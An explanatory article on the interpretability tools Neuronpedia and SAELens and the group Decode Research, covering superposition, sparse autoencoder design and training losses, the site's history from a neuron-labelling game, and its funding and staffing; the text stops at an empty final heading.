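# Neuronpedia, SAELens and Decode Research: shared tools for interpreting the features of language models

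## Sparse autoencoders and the work they require

Neuronpedia is a free public website where visitors can see what a single internal component of a language model responds to, try it on their own text, and manipulate it to change the model's output. SAELens is an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, the small auxiliary networks that find many of the components on the site. Decode Research is the small group that builds and operates Neuronpedia and hosts the SAELens code. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Ashgro Inc as the site's fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and administers donations for a project without charitable status of its own. The Decode donation page collects money for both tools together.

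The tools are for interpretability research, which tries to work out how the computation inside an AI model produces its behaviour. Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number it computes, but nothing labels what those numbers represent, and the most obvious way to interpret them worked poorly.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Its activations at an internal location are the numbers it computes there while processing one token. Gemma 2 2B is a small open-weight model from Google, so anyone can download its parameters and inspect its activations. It has 26 layers, and between layers it carries 2,304 numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum,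 Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the total, so a large error in its output may do little harm, while a large error in the stream damages everything computed after it.

Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose individual units are the model's neurons. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, although the natural first guess was that each stands for one. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns rather little from seeing one active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, built at the AI company Anthropic. The neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue,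 HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An older image model had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed an explanation that others had already suggested. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.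 The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading taken along any overlapping direction is slightly wrong.

A network can store two features in one number and usually recover both. Suppose features a and b are never negative, and the network stores h = a − b. Then h equals a when only a is present, and −b when only b is present. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, recovers a from h and b from −h without error. This fails only when both features are present, which hardly ever happens if each is rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the general result for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that a ReLU readout leaves unexplained approaches zero, while every linear readout leaves at least half unexplained.

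Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn this trick when trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, like a and b above. At 90%, it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much carried over to real ones.

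Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, going as far as models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training reduces the loss, it favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

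Researchers disagree again about how much superposition explains in full-sized models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that it is the wrong explanation for the classic image-model neurons. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that language-model neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Its first author, Curt Tigges, is also one of SAELens's four authors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them, and finds a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures 23 open models and finds that larger ones need a smaller share of their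 neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Neuronpedia and SAELens were developed when most of the field held the older view that neurons are the wrong thing to look at.

### The autoencoder

On that view, the remedy is to leave the model alone and train a second, much simpler network on its activations. A sparse autoencoder consists of two equations:

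$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation vector at one location for one token, n numbers long. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has M rows, one for each unit of the autoencoder, and multiplying it by x scores how well the activations match each row's pattern. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts each score up or down. The activation function σ then sets the low scores to zero, leaving f, a list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. In the second equation, each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's activation space. The autoencoder multiplies each active unit's column by its entry in f, sums the results, and adds a fixed offset $b_{dec}$ to get $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases so that $\hat{x}$ is close to x and few entries of f are nonzero. Designs differ mainly in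 how they limit the number of nonzero entries.

M, the number of units, is much larger than n, the number of activations, which makes sense if the model has more features than dimensions. The smallest autoencoders that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 units for 2,304 activations, so a single autoencoder, covering one location in one layer, holds about 75 million learned numbers. In the successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) aimed for between 10 and 150 active units per token. The autoencoder thus turns thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually into a short list of which units are active and how strongly.

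The encoder is deliberately simple. Recovering a long sparse list exactly from a shorter vector is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast in general as the problem grows, but mathematicians have developed many sophisticated approximations. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple network over these partly because it can handle billions of training examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger solver might recover information the model itself can't use. An encoder built much like one of the model's own MLP layers should be about as good as the model at reading superposed features, and no better. The argument is appealing, but Shi and colleagues point out that later researchers adopted it without testing it.

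In the run they examined most closely, Bricken and colleagues turned the 512 neurons into 4,096 units. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, reports separate units for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. It also reports that a human rater, who did not know which were units and which were neurons, rated the units much more interpretable.

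Each of these units is a latent, which the autoencoder learns in training and which may or may not match a real feature of the model under study. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, as do many pages on Neuronpedia. Lieberum and colleagues chose "latent" to distinguish the autoencoder's units from the model's features.

The distinction between latents and features matters most when people count them. The researcher chooses the number of latents, M, before training. Bricken and colleagues fitted autoencoders with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents to the same 512 neurons. The total of more than 30 million latents in Gemma Scope is therefore not an estimate of how many features Gemma 2 has, and Lieberum and colleagues say that many of those latents probably overlap. Some latents never become active. Shi and colleagues cite an autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about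 12 million of the 34 million latents ever did. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular.

### A million latents without labels

A freshly trained autoencoder consists of two large matrices and two lists of offsets. It has no labels to show, for example, that a particular latent relates to legal language. To find out what each latent represents, someone must run the model and the autoencoder together over a large amount of text, keep the passages on which the latent is most active, and work out which output words it makes more likely. Then a person or another language model must write a label, and someone must put all of this into a database with pages that people can read.

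Even a small model can have more latents than one person could reasonably inspect. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three locations in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Even at the smallest width, these 78 autoencoders have about 1.28 million latents in total. A person who spent one minute on each latent would need more than ten years of full-time work.

An individual can train and test a single autoencoder. Shi and colleagues list two published protocols for training one on 500 million tokens. They also list a standard set of quality tests that takes under two hours per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup. Covering a whole model takes far more work. For Gemma Scope, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. This took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3,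 OpenAI's large model of 2020. The saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

Most of the difficulty was in storing and moving data. The activations from one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the team saved them because storing them for 10 to 100 days cost at most about a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Training a single autoencoder at full speed meant reading more than a gibibyte of data per second, so the engineers built shared servers that fed many training runs from the same disk reads. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the larger successor suite, reports roughly 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

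In its 2023 summary, Anthropic predicted that the next main obstacle would be "engineering rather than science". A large laboratory can assign engineers to the problem, but a doctoral student or an independent researcher usually can't. Lieberum and colleagues say that research with sparse autoencoders outside industry had stayed limited because of the cost of training a full suite. By publishing their weights, they spared others the largest expense. But anyone who downloads several hundred unlabelled autoencoders still has to do all the work that comes after training. That work is the same for everyone, so it makes far more sense to do it once and share the results than to have every research group repeat it.

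The two tools divide this work. With SAELens, a researcher can load a published autoencoder in a few lines of code or train a new one. Neuronpedia handles storage, labelling and display. It also runs the models on its own servers, so visitors can test ideas with "no setup and no GPU" (Neuronpedia, *Introduction*). A GPU is the kind of chip on which these models run. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that by March 2025 it held over four terabytes of data from 11 models, including more than 60 million latents and similar objects and more than 50 million written explanations. Google DeepMind has plenty of engineers of its own, but it still sent readers of both Gemma Scope releases to Neuronpedia for the interactive demonstration.

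These tools are free to use, but servers, storage and the maintainers' time cost money, and the people who benefit most are often the least able to pay. One open question is how to fund such tools. Another is what would happen to SAELens and Neuronpedia if researchers came to prefer neurons, or something else entirely, to sparse autoencoders. SAELens is named after sparse autoencoders, Neuronpedia was rebuilt around them in 2024, and the main contents of both are latents.

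## From a neuron-guessing game to Decode Research

Neuronpedia was originally about neurons. In 2023, after leaving his previous startup, Johnny Lin asked the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours what he might do next. Its advisers introduced him to William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, who informally suggested tools the field could use. About three weeks later Lin had a working website for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that runs on an ordinary computer. Lin says he built it from OpenAI's data and code for explaining neurons automatically. He added material from Neuroscope, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's collection of the texts that most activate each neuron.

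### The game

The site started as a reference work and soon became a game. Players saw one neuron at a time, with the passages that activated it most, and guessed what the passages had in common. They could vote for an existing explanation or write a new one, which the site scored by having a language model predict the neuron's activity from it. The first puzzles came from layer 6. Lin later added pixel-art characters, leaderboards, a hat shop, and a second mode in which players checked one another's explanations. He hoped millions of people would play every day, as they do with Wordle.

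That summer Lin asked for money on Manifund, a website where projects request charitable grants in public. Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 and praised the design, but was unsure whether the game would spread or do much for AI safety. Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, enjoyed playing but doubted that naming neurons was useful, and asked, "Can't the network generate the explanation itself?" Lin answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had already written the explanations that players started from, but they weren't very good and he wanted people to improve them. He thought it might also be useful to record how players arrived at a good explanation.

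The results gave Lin some support. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. (An earlier update on Manifund gave a total of about 20,000, without separating the players' explanations from GPT-4's.) But players could see the existing explanations first and vote for GPT-4's if they were satisfied with it, so they had most reason to write a new one where GPT-4 had done badly. Lin's comparison therefore shows that people could often improve a poor label, but it doesn't show that they label neurons better than GPT-4 in general.

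Makiievskyi's objection was stronger on scale. Lin told players that scoring one explanation cost about $0.24, which he paid himself. He first limited each player to three new explanations a day, then raised the limit to ten. His long-term plan also supported part of the objection, because he hoped to use the players' work to train models that could explain neurons accurately, which would have made the players unnecessary.

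Lin said he closed the game because it helped with only one part of one research question, and he wanted to serve more researchers. He had also told Makiievskyi that the site would probably have to move beyond single neurons. The game had already begun to do so by including about 3,000 directions from early sparse autoencoders trained by Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart. Lin attributed the small number to a shortage of computing power.

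### Twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 Small

Joseph Bloom supplied a much larger set. He had studied computational biology and statistics and worked for more than two years at a software company that handled biomedical data. In July 2023, when Lin received his $2,500, Bloom received $25,000 through the same platform. According to Manifund, this paid for six months of independent research. That winter he joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where Nanda and Arthur Conmy supervised his work.

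In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Bloom released one autoencoder for the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. The stream is 768 numbers wide, and he gave each autoencoder 32 times as many latents:

$$768 \times 32 = 24{,}576 \text{ latents per layer}$$

$$24{,}576 \times 12 = 294{,}912 \text{ latents in total}$$

The site's page for the first of them, Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, lists 24,576 latents. Each latent has a feature dashboard, a page that shows when it is active, which output words it promotes, and a proposed label. Lin's updates give a rounded total of 295,000 dashboards. Some show little because many latents in the early layers never became active. Bloom's percentages for each layer imply that about 18,000 latents, or 6% of the total, were inactive.

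Bloom could train a full set because training had become much quicker. A week earlier, he had needed 20 hours for an autoencoder with about 50,000 latents. The new ones, with half as many, took about three hours each. He attributed much of the improvement to a technique for reviving inactive latents, then found a bug in his implementation and concluded that part of the improvement came from training fewer latents. Other researchers tested the autoencoders within days. One found that they reconstructed the model's activations much less well than Bloom had reported. Riggs worked out that this was because they were accurate only on passages of up to 128 tokens, the length Bloom had used in training.

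Without waiting for an invitation, Lin generated data for about the first 3,000 latents in each layer and uploaded them to the site. He then told Bloom, adding that he hoped Bloom didn't mind. He named the set "res-jb", for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", and the two uploaded the rest together.

Players could not have labelled this many latents. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, so Bloom's autoencoders had exactly eight times as many latents as the model has neurons, and about 29 times the number of explanations that players had submitted (10,000). At $0.24 each, scoring one explanation per latent would have cost about $71,000. Lin and Bloom instead had GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, write the labels, which they admitted were "not currently amazing". Makiievskyi's suggestion had become normal practice because there were so many latents, not because the labels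 had improved much.

Lin credits Bloom's direction for the decision in early 2024 to close the game and focus on tools for researchers. Bloom had compared sparse autoencoders to DNA sequencing. Sequencing a genome doesn't cure disease by itself, but much of modern biology depends on databases that connect genes and proteins to disease. In a new funding request on Manifund, Lin used the same comparison to argue for a shared database of what researchers find inside language models.

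Lin and Bloom announced the new Neuronpedia in March 2024, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lin worked full time on engineering, design and the product, while Bloom helped set the direction and decide what to build. They expected some of their tools to prove useless, and others to be useful only until researchers had settled a particular question. They said they were cautiously optimistic about sparse autoencoders, and hoped the site would help people find out quickly if the method was bad. The announcement also said that Neuronpedia was not an AI safety organisation. That month the site opened its API, which lets other people's programs use its data and functions.

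Neuronpedia returned to individual neurons on a large scale much later. In November 2026, it announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

### A library and an organisation

SAELens grew out of the code that Bloom used to train his autoencoders. In his post about them he called the code "pretty crazy right now", but it already had instructions, a tutorial and a short command that loaded an autoencoder together with its model. Later in 2024, the documentation on Bloom's personal website, *SAELens Training* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), credited both Bloom and David Chanin, an interpretability researcher who was by then helping to run the project. The package page for version 3.0.0, *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), lists both as maintainers and still gives Bloom's personal account as the home of the code.

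The SAELens code is now in Decode Research's GitHub account, where it is the only public repository. The current documentation, Decode Research's *SAELens*, covers version 6 and lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin, in that order, as the authors to cite. Bloom and Tigges have both left Decode, so the list is a poor guide to who maintains the library today.

Decode Research dates from 2024. Lin and Bloom most likely founded it between spring and autumn, because the March announcement named them but no organisation, and a funding request later that year described Bloom as a cofounder of Decode Research, "building Neuronpedia". Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom made that request for *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a study of latents that tend to be active together. Tigges had joined by the time of the Manifund grant request *decode research compute for generating dashboards*, which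 names Lin, Bloom and Tigges as the team. They planned to generate 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, about 135 times as many as Bloom's set had needed, and had finished about a fifth of them when they applied.

Decode is legally a project inside Ashgro Inc, its fiscal sponsor, not a separate charity. Decode runs Neuronpedia, although the home page describes the site more loosely as Lin's creation, "supported by" Decode Research and several outside funders.

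### Who does the work

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed Decode as Bloom's affiliation. He has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He says he runs its White Box Evaluations team, which examines the insides of models for signs that they might deceive people about their aims.

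Tigges also left, and later wrote the 2026 defence of neurons with Kowal and others. The grantmaker who answered the request in Manifund's *support for saelens and other decode research projects* regretted the departure, because Tigges had been the main person at Decode with a research background. The grantmaker had asked Chanin to apply, and funded the request in full. With Bloom as mentor, Chanin had worked on a well-regarded paper about feature absorption, a fault in which one latent fires in place of another on some inputs. Duong is credited as a SAELens author.

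By 2026, Lin ran Neuronpedia and Chanin maintained SAELens. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) credit Chanin with that spring's SAELens update. They credit Michael Hanna with changes to circuit-tracer, a separate library for tracing how features influence one another. Chanin also trains autoencoders for others to use, and the home page lists five such releases, including sets for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

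Very few people work on these tools, given how many researchers use them. When Lin asked for money in early 2024, he was working more than 70 hours a week and spending the rest of his time thinking about the site. He did all the coding and design, fixed bugs, answered requests, ran the servers and looked for grants. His earlier funding had run out by 9 February, and he was paying the bills himself. He wanted to hire contractors, and named a lack of money for servers as one way the project could fail.

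Lin described some of the site's technical problems in messages to users. When one server ran out of memory and crashed so badly that he couldn't restart it, he set up a replacement with eight times as much memory and promised to look for the cause the next day. Another time, someone ran many searches at once while he was asleep, which triggered a bug in third-party software and took the site down for a while.

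More people have helped since then, but the team still has to choose between tasks. In early 2025 it paused most major changes for about two months to prepare Neuronpedia's code for public release. Lin wrote at the time that adding features for each research collaboration didn't scale, because Decode had too few engineers. AI coding tools have eased this somewhat. In *Introducing* (2026), Lin says that interp-engine, the new software that runs all of Neuronpedia's production work, was built with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance". Blog updates also rose from five between March and December 2025 to eight between January and early November 2026.

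The risk is greater for the website than for the library. SAELens continued after its original author left, partly because Chanin had been maintaining it with Bloom since 2024. If everyone stopped working on it, installed copies would keep running on researchers' own machines, at least until changes in other software broke them. Neuronpedia needs someone to pay for its servers and restart them when they fail, and it has never run without Lin. Since 2025 anyone has been able to copy the code and public data and run another version, so the resource could outlast his involvement. But a successor would need money for GPUs and time to learn how the parts fit together. When Lin released the code, he thought the biggest risk was that it wasn't documented or organised well enough for other people to use.

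## How SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders

According to the version 6 guide, the maintainers of SAELens expect most people to load existing autoencoders rather than train new ones. People who load an autoencoder inherit the choices of whoever trained it, such as the layer it reads, the text it was trained on and the number of latents it activates on each token. The person training the autoencoder makes most of those choices at the start of the run.

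### From text to a saved autoencoder

The researcher first picks a model and a location inside it. SAELens usually reads activations through TransformerLens, an open library that gives each internal location of a model a standard name, called a hook name. The example run in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses a one-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. It uses the hook `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the model's only MLP block, which has 1,024 numbers per token. The autoencoder has 16 times as many latents, 16,384.

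The text comes from a dataset on Hugging Face, the website where researchers publish most open models and datasets. SAELens can stream the dataset during training, so the run starts right away and the full dataset doesn't have to fit on the researcher's disk. The code cuts the text into passages of fixed length, 256 tokens in the example, and runs the model on 16 of them at a time, recording the activations at the chosen hook. Longer passages give better autoencoders but slower runs. An early package page, SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, suggested 128 tokens because shorter passages took less compute. Bloom's GPT-2 Small autoencoders also stopped working well beyond that length.

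Tokens from the same passage tend to have similar activations, so training on a batch from one passage would fit the autoencoder to that passage's topic. The library therefore collects activations from many passages in a buffer, shuffles them, and draws batches of 4,096. A larger buffer mixes them better but takes more memory. In the example, the library also normalises the activations by multiplying them all by the same constant, so that their average length is the square root of n.

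For each batch, the code computes the reconstruction and a loss, then uses Adam, a standard optimisation method, to make small adjustments to the two matrices and the biases. The example autoencoder trains for 30,000 updates on about 123 million tokens. The sparsity penalty rises gradually over the first 5% of the updates, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls over the last 20%. During training, the library counts dead latents, which never become active, and sends this count and its other measurements to an online dashboard. It can also save checkpoints, and since October 2025, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), it can resume an interrupted run from one.

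Training produces a settings file and a file of weights. The maintainers estimate that training a decent autoencoder for a full-sized language model takes a matter of hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

### What the standard loss rewards

The oldest design in the library has a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second part, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations, which are never negative, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses.

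Suppose the model's activations are just two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each direction has length one. The latent activations (1.2, 1.6, 0) rebuild x exactly, and so do (0, 0, 2), because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is zero both times, so only the penalty differs. With λ = 0.1:

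$$0.1 \times (1.2 + 1.6) = 0.28 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 2 = 0.20$$

Training therefore favours the single latent. An encoder computes every activation in one step, so it can't search for the combination of latents with the lowest loss, but thousands of updates push it towards the lower-loss answer.

The sparsity penalty falls because of geometry, whatever the directions mean. The numbers 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are the sides of a right-angled triangle, whose longest side is always shorter than the other two combined. If the first two directions were real features of the model that often occurred together, the penalty would still be lower with one latent for the combination than with one for each. SAELens' *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data* describes the extreme case, in which one feature always appears with a more general one and the autoencoder encodes both in a single latent. This is a form of the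 feature absorption that Chanin studied.

Unless the decoder directions have a fixed length, the autoencoder can also lower the penalty by making them longer. For example, it could replace (0.6, 0.8) with (6, 8), activate the latent at 0.2 instead of 2, and still rebuild x exactly with a tenth of the penalty. Since version 6, SAELens has always multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

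A second problem appears even with the right latent. Suppose only the third latent is active, at strength a. The loss is now

$$(2 - a)^2 + 0.1a$$

and its slope is −2(2 − a) + 0.1, which is zero at a = 1.95. The accurate answer, a = 2, costs 0.2, while 1.95 costs 0.0025 in error and 0.195 in penalty, or 0.1975 altogether. The autoencoder therefore does better by reporting the latent as slightly weaker than it is. This is called shrinkage.

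In this simple case, the activation ends up λ/2 too low. If λ is 0.1, a latent that should have a strength of 2 loses 2.5%, one that should have a strength of 0.1 loses half, and one that should have a strength of 0.04 switches off. Researchers want the penalty to switch off weak latents, but it also weakens those that stay on, and a larger λ strengthens both effects. The fixed size of the reduction is also a reason to normalise activations. A λ that suits activations of length 2 would do almost nothing to activations of length 200, so without rescaling, different layers and models would need very different values of λ.

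### Other ways to keep latents off

The other designs in the library mostly avoid shrinkage by determining which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. Gated autoencoders were an early attempt at this. SAELens still supports them, but the documentation marks them as a legacy design, along with standard L1 and TopK autoencoders.

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. It has no sparsity penalty to shrink the remaining activations, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Its weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, although a comma probably needs fewer than a surname in a legal argument.

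BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With the default k of 100 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 409,600 highest scores in the batch, so one token might get 30 latents and another 300. If the autoencoder still selected latents this way after training, a token's latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. SAELens therefore saves the finished autoencoder as a JumpReLU autoencoder, which uses a fixed threshold.

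JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ. If the encoder's score for the latent is z, then

$$f = z \ \text{ if } z > \theta, \quad \text{otherwise } f = 0$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 2 stays at 2 and a score of 0.4 becomes zero. The penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of their total strength, so a strong latent adds no more to the penalty than a weak one, and shrinkage largely disappears.

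JumpReLU is harder to train because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Google DeepMind's version estimates the effect of moving a threshold from scores within a narrow band around it. If the band is too narrow, few scores fall inside it and the thresholds hardly move. The library's default width was 0.001 before version 6 and is now 0.05, and the maintainers recommend at least 2 billion training tokens. Anthropic's version replaces the count of active latents with a smooth curve that rises from zero and levels off. The maintainers find it somewhat easier to train, although it has more settings.

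Matryoshka autoencoders, which SAELens combines with BatchTopK, address absorption. In the example settings, the first 4,096 latents have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 8,192, then all 16,384, and the loss adds up the errors from the three reconstructions. This discourages a general latent in the first group from staying inactive on cases that a specialised latent in a later group covers, because the first group also has to reconstruct those cases without the later latents. The early latents tend to become general and frequently active, and the later ones more specific.

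This design runs more slowly, has more settings, and tends to cause feature hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few latents blends related features. Hedging gets worse as the innermost group gets narrower. Chanin still used the design for a small Alibaba model, and Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-0.8b* page lists his autoencoder for layer 11, which has about 65,000 latents.

Matching pursuit changes the encoder itself. An ordinary encoder scores all the latents at once, so it can count the same part of x twice when their directions overlap. In the earlier example, an encoder whose rows matched the three decoder directions would score the latents 1.2, 1.6 and 2. TopK with k = 2 would keep the last two and reconstruct x as (1.2, 3.2) instead of (1.2, 1.6). Training reduces this double counting by changing the encoder's rows, but it can't always remove it. A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks the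 best latent, subtracts its contribution, and scores the rest against what is left. Here it would pick the third latent, which reconstructs x exactly, and stop.

Matching pursuit picks latents one after another, so it can be 10 to 100 times slower than an ordinary encoder, in training and in use. Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of stronger solver. The maintainers recommend it only for research on new designs, and BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most other purposes.

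### Measuring a run

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here x̄ is the average activation vector, and both sums run over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0.

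Explained variance and the number of active latents should be read together, because an autoencoder with more active latents will nearly always reconstruct better. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained three designs with about 32,000 latents on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. TopK and BatchTopK each explained 68% of the variance with 32 active latents per token. JumpReLU explained 76%, but with about 100 active latents, so the comparison can't show that JumpReLU is the better design.

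The third usual measurement is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x. The researcher runs the model on the same text with x and then with x̂, and compares how well it predicts each next token. This test can reveal damage that explained variance misses, because a small error in a direction that later layers use may matter more than a large error in one they don't use.

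The rise is often large enough to matter, and Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that it remains significant even with improved training methods. They keep the autoencoder fixed and fine-tune the language model to work with it, using a small set of additional weights. This reduces the rise, but the researcher then interprets a slightly different model from the original.

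### Where runs go wrong

Latents can die early in training. If an update pushes a latent's score below zero on every token, its ReLU always outputs zero, even after small changes to its encoder row. The latent then receives no gradient that could bring it back.

Early versions of SAELens used ghost gradients to revive dead latents. In the early example settings, once a latent had been inactive for 5,000 passes, the code replaced its ReLU with an exponential during training. An exponential is never flat, so a gradient could reach the latent again. Soon after Bloom released his GPT-2 Small autoencoders, someone pointed out a bug in this step. Bloom explained in an update to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that the code applied the ReLU before the exponential. Every dead latent therefore came out at exactly 1, and its encoder row still received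 no gradient. The autoencoders turned out quite well anyway, which suggests that such mistakes are hard to notice.

Version 6 removed ghost gradients. The documentation now suggests raising the sparsity penalty slowly, so that latents can learn useful directions before it reaches full strength. Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe adds a small separate loss that pushes up the scores of latents stuck below their thresholds.

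Good settings are also hard to reuse in another run. SAELens originally suggested a λ of 0.00008 for GPT-2 Small, while the current example, on a different model, uses 5. These values aren't directly comparable, because the effect of λ depends on how the code scales the activations and the error, and both have changed. A researcher who copies a value from an old post may get an autoencoder with nearly all its latents active, or nearly none.

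TopK and BatchTopK remove λ but still require a choice of k. Koriagin and colleagues, citing Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, note that a poor choice can cause latents to mix several features. The maintainers often see poor results when they train in bfloat16, a lower-precision number format that saves memory, and they aren't sure why. They advise finding a published autoencoder for a similar model and copying its settings file.

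The remaining difficulty is the volume of data. One of the 75-million-parameter autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B needs a manageable amount of GPU memory, about 1.2 gigabytes at full precision, including the gradients and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each parameter. The language model and the buffer also need memory. Stored activations take up far more space. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers wide, so at two bytes per number, the activations for 1.28 billion tokens at a single layer fill about 10.5 terabytes.

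SAELens can compute activations once and store them on disk, which makes it much quicker to try many settings on the same data. It can also generate them during training, which needs little disk space but runs the language model again for every experiment. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built its own library that uses only the second approach. The library trains TopK-style autoencoders and offers few options. According to its README, it can handle very large models and datasets without storing activations, but trying different settings is slower. The README contrasts this with SAELens, which it describes as caching activations on disk, although that caching is now optional.

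Koriagin and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations, replaying a smaller set many times to make up the total. For an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents, replaying 40 million distinct activations 32 times gave an explained variance within 0.005 of the best. Using the figures above, this reduces storage from 10.5 terabytes to about 330 gigabytes. Across their main experiments, the reduction ranged from 8 to 64 times, and wider autoencoders needed more distinct activations.

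The saving may be less harmless for rare features. If a feature appears on a share p of tokens, the chance that a set of U independent tokens doesn't contain it at all is

$$(1 - p)^U$$

A feature that appears on average once in 40 million tokens has about a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 40 million, and replaying the set cannot add it. Explained variance would hardly change, because such a rare feature contributes almost nothing to the average. Anyone looking for rare behaviour in a model therefore has reason to use more data than this rule suggests.

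### Synthetic data with known features

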